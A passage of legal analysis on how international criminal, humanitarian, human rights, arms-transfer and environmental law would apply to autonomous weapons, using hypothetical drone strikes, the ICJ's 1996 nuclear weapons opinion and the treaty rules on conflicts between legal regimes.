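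States could also create a separate offence of using an autonomous weapon without the required human control. The Rome Statute already makes it a war crime to use poison, certain gases and expanding bullets, even against enemy soldiers. In 2017 its member states added biological weapons, blinding lasers and weapons that injure with fragments X-rays can't detect, but only for states that accept the amendments. For a human-control offence, the prosecutor would have to prove that the colonel knowingly used the drones without the required control. She could be convicted whatever she expected to happen to the people at the tanker, and even if every drone hit an ammunition lorry.

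Such an offence would need a much clearer rule than "context-appropriate human judgement and control", because soldiers must be able to know in advance what is criminal. A court could apply a ban on launching a weapon that nobody can deactivate or that has no named officer in charge, but it would struggle to convict someone merely because their control was not appropriate to the context. States such as Israel and Australia, which don't regard human control as a separate legal duty, would also object to imprisoning an officer whose attack harmed no civilians. The offence would not cover the strike on the water tanker if the colonel and the lieutenant had kept the control the rule required.

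### Treaties that oblige states to punish

A treaty can require its parties to create offences in national law without any change to the Rome Statute. Article VII of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to enact penal laws against prohibited activities, covering everyone on its territory and its own citizens anywhere. In Britain the maximum sentence is life imprisonment, but accused people have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor suspected, and had no reason to suspect, that the object was a chemical weapon. A law on autonomous weapons could similarly protect a lieutenant whose superiors had given her false information about the software.

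The 1997 Mine Ban Convention requires states to punish the production and trade of anti-personnel mines as well as their use, so a similar rule on autonomous weapons could apply to engineers and their employers. It would also let prosecutors act before anyone had died.

The CCW's 1996 protocol on mines is much weaker. It requires penal sanctions for people who violate the protocol and "wilfully kill or cause serious injury to civilians" in an armed conflict. Nobody at the water tanker acted wilfully in the ordinary sense of the word, so a protocol on autonomous weapons that copied this clause would add very little. Negotiators in Geneva may well turn to it because it comes from their own treaty, and the text they adopted in September 2026 leaves individual responsibility to existing law. The 1996 protocol also requires armed forces to issue instructions and train their personnel, which would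 help establish what the lieutenant should have known.

A special offence matters most for soldiers, because ordinary criminal law treats them differently. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder over the downing of flight MH17. The airliner had probably been mistaken for a military aircraft, but this didn't help the men, because the court found that they had no right to take part in the fighting and so were not entitled to shoot at any aircraft. The colonel is entitled to attack ammunition lorries, so a prosecutor can't simply charge her with murder when an attack on one goes wrong.

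Duties to criminalise depend on governments prosecuting their own officers, which many are reluctant to do. The Geneva Conventions partly address this for grave breaches by requiring every party to search for suspects of any nationality and either try them or hand them over to another state that will. A treaty on autonomous weapons could include the same duty. Suspects from states outside the treaty could then face trial if they travelled to a party, provided the offence also existed in customary law or they had acted on a party's territory.

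### The ICC prosecutor's policy on AI

The ICC Office of the Prosecutor published its *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* in March 2025 and the final version on 3 December. The policy explains how the office will treat crimes that people commit or assist by digital means. It does not expand the Court's jurisdiction, as CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes* points out.

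According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the policy recognises that AI can facilitate international crimes and that it is necessary to understand how autonomous AI systems affect responsibility. The policy does not settle that question. In the ICC Bar Association's *Position Paper* on the draft, the association's working group on AI had said that the draft did not adequately explain who is responsible for what a partly autonomous or opaque system does, and had asked how Articles 25 and 28 would apply.

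The prosecutor could not have closed the gap with a policy, because a policy does not bind the judges, who must apply Article 30 as it stands. The policy may be more useful on evidence. It describes electronic information as central to investigations and commits the office to improving its ability to collect, authenticate and preserve it. The colonel's knowledge would be hard to prove from witnesses alone, but a computer record could show that she opened the test report the evening before the launch.

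## How these bodies of law combine over one weapon

An export official, a human rights judge and an ICC prosecutor could all examine the same strike, and each would apply only part of the law. International judges have seldom had to combine these parts for one weapon. The International Court of Justice did so for nuclear weapons in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the closest thing to a precedent for autonomous weapons.

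### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

The case began as a campaign by organisations of doctors, lawyers and peace activists, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026), whose writer took part in it. In December 1994 the General Assembly asked the Court whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was "in any circumstance permitted under international law". Advisory opinions answer questions from UN bodies and do not bind states. The United States, Britain, France and others urged the judges not to answer, arguing partly that the question was abstract and that an opinion might undermine disarmament talks. The judges replied that they could answer abstract questions and could not tell whether an opinion would help or harm the talks.

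The Court first considered which bodies of law mattered. Some states argued that any nuclear strike would violate the right to life in Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Others said the Covenant was not meant to regulate weapons in war. The Court held that the right to life continues to apply in wartime, but that IHL, as the more specific law (lex specialis), determines which killings in battle are arbitrary. A judge therefore could not conclude from the Covenant alone that killing a soldier with a particular weapon was arbitrary. The Court also found that the ban on genocide would matter only if someone used the weapon with intent to destroy a group, which would depend on the case.

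Several states also relied on environmental law. They cited the rule in Additional Protocol I against methods of warfare likely to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to nature, and declarations from 1972 and 1992 that states must not let activities under their control damage other countries' environment. Opponents answered that environmental treaties were mainly for peacetime and did not mention nuclear weapons. The Court accepted that states have a general duty to respect the environment of other states. It did not believe the treaties were meant to take away a state's right to defend itself, but it said states must consider the environment when they judge whether an attack is necessary and proportionate.

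On this approach, environmental law adds environmental harm to what somebody must weigh before using a weapon, but does not ban the weapon. A munition that recognises fuel lorries won't detect that one is parked beside a reservoir unless its designers gave it a map of reservoirs. A planner can exclude the reservoir's banks from the search area, so environmental law is a better argument for limiting that area than for requiring a person to approve every shot.

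That left the UN Charter, the law of armed conflict and the nuclear weapons treaties as the most relevant law. The Charter does not mention particular weapons. The judges said that even necessary and proportionate self-defence must comply with IHL. They also held that threatening to use force is unlawful if carrying out the threat would be unlawful. A government that advertised a system for automatic retaliation would therefore need to show that the retaliation could be lawful.

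The judges found no treaty that banned the use of nuclear weapons everywhere. Treaties on who may own, station or test them might foreshadow a ban, but did not amount to one. The judges found no ban in customary law either. The General Assembly had repeatedly declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal, but many states had voted against those resolutions or abstained, and a number of states still relied on nuclear deterrence.

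IHL applied to nuclear weapons even though most of its principles predated them. The Court said that these principles apply to all weapons, including future ones, as does the law of neutrality, which protects states that stay out of a war. Governments no longer dispute that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about what follows from that, as the judges did about nuclear weapons in 1996.

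All fourteen judges agreed that a nuclear strike must comply with both the Charter and the law of armed conflict. The Court concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but that it could not say whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote decided it. Three of the seven who opposed it had also voted against the finding that there was no universal ban, while the other four had supported that finding.

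The passage about survival is hard to reconcile with the point all the judges agreed on. If force in self-defence must always comply with IHL, the danger to the state has no bearing on whether its weapon is indiscriminate. A government fighting for its existence might still cite the passage to defend releasing unsupervised drones, but the defence would be poor because the Court said only that it could not reach a conclusion. It had complained that no state defending limited nuclear strikes had specified when they would be justified.

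### The Court on human rights in war, 2004 and 2005

The 1996 opinion gave IHL the leading role in any case about a death in battle. The International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall in the OPT*, its 2004 opinion on the barrier Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory, left more room for human rights law. The Court rejected Israel's argument that human rights treaties protect citizens only from their own government in peacetime. It said that some rights fall under IHL alone, some under human rights law alone, and some under both, and that it would consider both bodies of law, with IHL as lex specialis. It also held that the Covenant applies to what a state does abroad when it exercises jurisdiction there, as Israel had done in the occupied territory for over 37 years.

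A year later the International Court of Justice decided a case that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had brought against Uganda. According to the press release for *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), Uganda had violated the ban on force, human rights law and IHL. The judges repeated their 2004 statement about the three kinds of rights but left out the words "lex specialis". In a passage reproduced by CRIN, a children's rights organisation, they discussed the rules on occupation, then listed breaches of both human rights and humanitarian treaties.

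Many lawyers infer that the Court now applies the two bodies of law side by side. But the Court did not explain the omission, and most of the acts in that case, such as killing civilians and training children to fight, violate both bodies of law. The case does not show which would prevail if IHL allowed a killing that human rights law forbade.

An autonomous gun in an occupied town could raise that question. If the gun shoots an enemy fighter whom soldiers could easily have arrested, a judge who followed the 1996 opinion closely would ask whether the fighter was a lawful target. A judge who preferred the later cases could also ask whether anyone had considered arresting him.

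### Asking the Court about autonomous weapons

No government appears to have proposed asking the International Court of Justice for a similar opinion on autonomous weapons. The General Assembly has the power to request one, and the judges in 1996 thought it irrelevant that other bodies were already negotiating about nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) already affirms that the Charter, IHL and human rights law apply to autonomous weapons, so the Assembly would gain little by asking whether they do. It would be more useful to ask whether these laws already require human control, and of what kind.

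A request for an advisory opinion would probably pass. The Assembly approved its request on nuclear weapons by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions, and in October 2026 more than twice as many states voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons in its disarmament committee. The Court took about nineteen months to answer the nuclear weapons request in the 1990s. At that pace, a request early in 2027 would produce an opinion in the second half of 2028, as the Geneva experts' mandate is running out.

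The Court's answer might disappoint campaigners because, in its own words, it "states the existing law and does not legislate". In 1996 the judges treated the Assembly's repeated requests for a convention against nuclear weapons as a sign of what states wanted rather than of what the law already was. The resolutions on autonomous weapons also call for negotiations. The judges could well find that existing law contains no separate duty of human control, and governments that oppose a treaty would then quote them for decades.

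But the Court also said that states must never use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. If the Court held that this rule covers any weapon whose effects its users cannot anticipate, its opinion would be strong evidence of what the law requires of every state, including those that can block a protocol in Geneva.

### How lawyers fit treaties together

Until the Court answers such a question, lawyers have to combine the rules themselves. Their main guide is the International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), a set of conclusions by a group of its members, who drew on a study by their chair, Koskenniemi (2006). The conclusions are advisory, because the Commission "took note" of them and commended them to the General Assembly (IELP Blog, *ILC Report on “Fragmentation” is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link*, 2006). But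 much of the advice explains the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which binds its parties.

The conclusions distinguish between rules that help to interpret each other and rules that conflict, so that a state or a judge must choose between them. Before treating rules as conflicting, lawyers should try to interpret them together, reading them as far as possible as "a single set of compatible obligations".

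A more specific rule normally has priority because it takes better account of the circumstances, but the general rule remains in force and applies to anything the specific one leaves out. The group gives a treaty on the uses of a particular weapon as an example of a special regime. A protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore be one, and human rights law would fill its gaps. According to the group, if a special regime fails, for example because important members withdraw, the general law applies again.

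This priority has exceptions. States cannot contract out of peremptory rules such as the ban on genocide. A specific rule may also have to yield if it would defeat the purpose of the general law or harm third parties whom the general law protects. For a protocol on weapons, the obvious third parties are civilians.

Article 30 of the Vienna Convention deals with successive treaties on the same subject. If all the parties to the later treaty were also parties to the earlier one, the later treaty prevails where the two are incompatible. If the parties differ, a state that has joined both must meet its obligations to each group, and may end up breaching one of them. The Commission's group adds that the date matters little when the treaties belong to different fields. A protocol adopted in 2028 would therefore not override the 1966 Covenant merely because it was newer.

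Under Article 31(3), lawyers interpreting a treaty must take into account any later agreement between the parties about its meaning, any later practice that shows such an agreement, and any other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties. These other rules are especially useful for interpreting open-ended words such as "arbitrary" in the Covenant or "feasible" in the rules on precautions, whose meaning can change as technology and law develop.

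Its reach depends on who has joined which treaty. In 2006 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel decided that it had to take another treaty into account only if that treaty bound every WTO member. On that reading, a protocol on autonomous weapons would rarely affect the Covenant, which has many more parties than the CCW. The Commission's group is more flexible and thinks a treaty can also matter if it has become customary law or is evidence of what the parties understand a term to mean.

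Negotiators can avoid much of this uncertainty with a saving clause, which states what other law their treaty leaves unchanged. Article 10 of the Rome Statute is a good model. It prevents the Statute's definitions from narrowing existing or developing international law, so nobody can argue that an act is lawful in war merely because the ICC cannot prosecute it. A protocol on autonomous weapons could state that it does not reduce any obligation under the UN Charter, human rights law or other weapons treaties, whereas Article 2 of the CCW preserves only obligations under IHL.

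### How a control rule could strengthen or weaken other law

Suppose a binding protocol required that a person be able to deactivate an autonomous weapon for as long as it was in the air. The UN Human Rights Committee generally does not consider killings that comply with IHL arbitrary, but it considers IHL violations that endanger civilians to violate the right to life too. If a drone without a working link to its operator killed a civilian, the death could then be both an IHL violation and an arbitrary killing. Export officials would have to consider whether a buyer meant to fly such drones. If dozens of armed forces managed to keep a link, other governments would find it harder to claim that the precaution was infeasible. The effect on criminal law would be smaller because the ICC's judges cannot extend a crime by analogy.

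A weak protocol could have the opposite effect. If it required only one assessment before launch, and a government's drone killed a family in the second hour of its flight, the government could argue in a human rights court that the protocol was the lex specialis and that its officers had made the assessment. A judge who relied only on the 1996 opinion might accept this.

The family's lawyers would have several answers. A protocol can set a minimum without settling everything a state must do, and the words "at least" in the control paragraph would make clear that this one does so. The duty in Additional Protocol I to take constant care to spare civilians would also remain in force for its parties. The Geneva Conventions do not let states make special agreements that leave protected people worse off. The protocol would not help a government whose police had used the drone in peacetime.

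The history of landmines suggests that a weak text can also give governments a respectable reason not to join a stronger one. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States joined the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines but not the 1997 ban, and they can truthfully say that they follow international rules on mines. But the protocol did not prevent other states from adopting the ban.

The new Geneva instrument may not be a treaty. The experts' mandate includes recommending its legal nature, according to Anews. A non-binding text could not displace a treaty as lex specialis, though a court might use it as evidence of what governments consider feasible.

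### What "control" means in each law

"Control" is harder to interpret because lawyers use the word, and often the phrase "effective control", in at least five established senses that bear on autonomous weapons.

| Where the term matters | What someone controls | Usual test | If control is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-control requirement | A weapon or its effects | Disputed, from limits set before launch to a person choosing each target | The state breaches the requirement |
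| Human rights law abroad | Territory or a person | The state runs the area, or its agents have power over the person | The state usually owes that person no human rights duties |
| State responsibility | A private armed group | The state directs the particular operation | The group's act is not the state's act |
| Criminal liability of commanders | Subordinates | The commander can prevent or punish their crimes | The commander is not liable for their crimes |
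| Environmental law | Activities that could harm other states | The activity takes place under the state's jurisdiction or control | The state has no duty to prevent the harm |

Suppose an army occupies a town where a friendly militia guards its own warehouse. The army arms the militia but does not direct it. One night the guards switch on an autonomous gun and go home. The gun, whose radio link has failed, kills a baker on his way to work.

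The army runs the town, so the baker was within the occupying state's jurisdiction. That state had to take reasonable steps to protect him and must investigate his death. But it did not direct the guards' actions that night, so their conduct is probably not attributable to it. The militia's leader can discipline the guards, which gives him effective control over them in the criminal sense. Nobody controlled the gun. Whether there was "effective control" can therefore depend on which body of law is applied.

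A state may also control a weapon closely without having jurisdiction over the target under human rights law. For example, an operator may follow one man through a foreign desert for an hour, with a clear picture and a working abort button. If the operator's state has no troops there, a human rights court may still decide that the man was outside that state's jurisdiction.

The last column of the table also shows why a human-control requirement would be unusual. Under other rules, a government or commander usually benefits from having had no control, but under this requirement the lack of control would itself be the violation. Negotiators should therefore avoid the phrase "effective control" in a protocol, because a judge could easily import a test that courts developed for militias. The Commission's group says that a term with a recognised meaning in customary law may bring that meaning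 into a treaty.

### One munition across a border

Suppose an ally sells a state at war loitering munitions that search for armoured vehicles by themselves. A colonel approves their use beyond radio range, despite a warning in a test report that they drift when someone jams their satellite signal. One evening a captain launches eight of them over farmland near the border with a neutral state.

The enemy jams the signal, and one munition loses contact with the captain after 11 minutes. It crosses the border after 25 minutes. Nine minutes later it misidentifies an armoured police van as a troop carrier, dives and kills four police officers. The explosion ruptures a fuel tank, and diesel runs into a river that supplies a town.

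The last column of the next table assumes that all three states have joined a treaty on such weapons. The treaty requires that a person be able to deactivate the weapon throughout its flight and that the weapon shut down if it loses contact. It also bans transferring weapons that cannot meet this standard and requires states to punish people who knowingly use them.

| Law | Question | Who answers, and where | Existing law | With the control treaty |
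|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control | May the state own these munitions? | Launching state, at meetings of treaty parties | Yes | No, if nobody can deactivate them |
| IHL and neutrality | Did officers take feasible precautions and respect neutral territory? | Launching state, in talks or, if both states accept it, the International Court of Justice | Precautions doubtful, neutrality probably violated | Separate breach when contact was lost |
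| Use of force | Was this force against the neighbour, and may it strike back? | Launching state, at the Security Council | First point disputed, probably no right to strike back | Unchanged |
| Human rights | Were the officers within the state's jurisdiction, and were the killings arbitrary? | Launching state, at a regional court or the UN Human Rights Committee | Regional court may refuse the case, Committee would probably hear it | Arbitrariness easier to prove, jurisdiction unchanged |
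| State responsibility | Whose act was it, and what does that state owe? | Launching state, in talks or the same court | Launching state's act, compensation probably due | Second and simpler ground for compensation |
| Arms transfers | Should the ally have refused the sale? | Ally, in its own courts | Probably not | Yes, the sale itself is a breach |
| Criminal law | Did anyone have the required intent or knowledge? | Colonel and captain, in national courts or the ICC | Probably no war crime | Colonel could be guilty of a national offence |
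| Environmental law | Did the state take reasonable care to prevent pollution abroad? | Launching state, in talks or the same court | Arguable | Lack of care easier to prove |

Neutrality is the neighbour's best claim under existing law. Neutral territory is inviolable, and states usually pay for accidental violations. In April 1944 American bombers hit the Swiss town of Schaffhausen by mistake, killing 40 people, and the United States later compensated Switzerland. The neighbour does not have to prove that anyone aimed at it, which would be the difficulty in claiming that the strike was a use of force. It might also claim for the spilled diesel. One spill falls far short of the "widespread, long-term and severe" damage in Additional Protocol I, but the general duty to respect other states' environment has no such threshold. After the 1990 invasion of Kuwait, the Security Council declared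 Iraq liable for environmental damage, and a UN commission awarded about $5 billion for it.

### Where the laws help each other, conflict or leave gaps

The control treaty would help most where one fact could support several claims, such as the munition's 23 minutes of flight without contact. Under the treaty, that fact would prove a breach by the launching state, help to show that the killings were arbitrary and that the state had taken too little care over pollution, and give prosecutors a case against the colonel. It would also rebut the argument that the deaths would have happened anyway, which usually makes compensation difficult, because the munition would never have reached the border if it had shut down when it lost contact.

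The same treaty would make it easier to hold the ally responsible for assisting, because it would bind both states. The ally would still have to know how the buyer meant to use the weapons. It would probably have learned from its own tests that they could not shut down.

IHL and human rights law could conflict over the four deaths. The launching state would argue that IHL decides whether the killings were arbitrary, because the attack was part of a war, and that its officers made an honest mistake. The neighbour would reply that its country was at peace, and that nobody may kill police officers at a roadblock when they threaten no one. The 1996 opinion seems to favour the launching state, because it refers to deaths caused by a weapon in warfare. But a specific rule is preferred because it suits the circumstances better, and rules for battle don't suit a road in a country that has no part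 in the war. The neighbour therefore has the stronger argument, although no court has settled the point.

Control rules could also conflict with rules on explosives. If the munition had shut down after 11 minutes as the treaty required, it would have fallen on farmland with a live warhead. A 2003 CCW protocol requires states to clear such remnants after the fighting, but a farmer might find the warhead first. Drafters could require the munition to disarm itself when it shuts down, much as the 1907 rules required drifting sea mines to become harmless.

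Some gaps would remain even if the three states joined the treaty. The International Court of Justice can hear the neighbour's claim only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and the families can complain to the UN Human Rights Committee only if the launching state has accepted that procedure. The neighbour's prosecutors could charge the captain with negligent homicide, but she could claim immunity for official acts, and her government would be very unlikely to hand her over. If the neighbour had not joined the treaty, it normally could not bring a claim for a breach and would have to rely on existing law.

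Some types of weapon could also be left out. ICRAC, a group of academics and other specialists who campaign for limits on military robots, is concerned that a CCW protocol might not cover the automated release of nuclear and other non-conventional weapons. It wants the General Assembly to set up a forum that could deal with all weapons and with human rights as well as IHL. Otherwise, states could have a binding rule on the munition that killed the police officers but only political promises about a nuclear missile.
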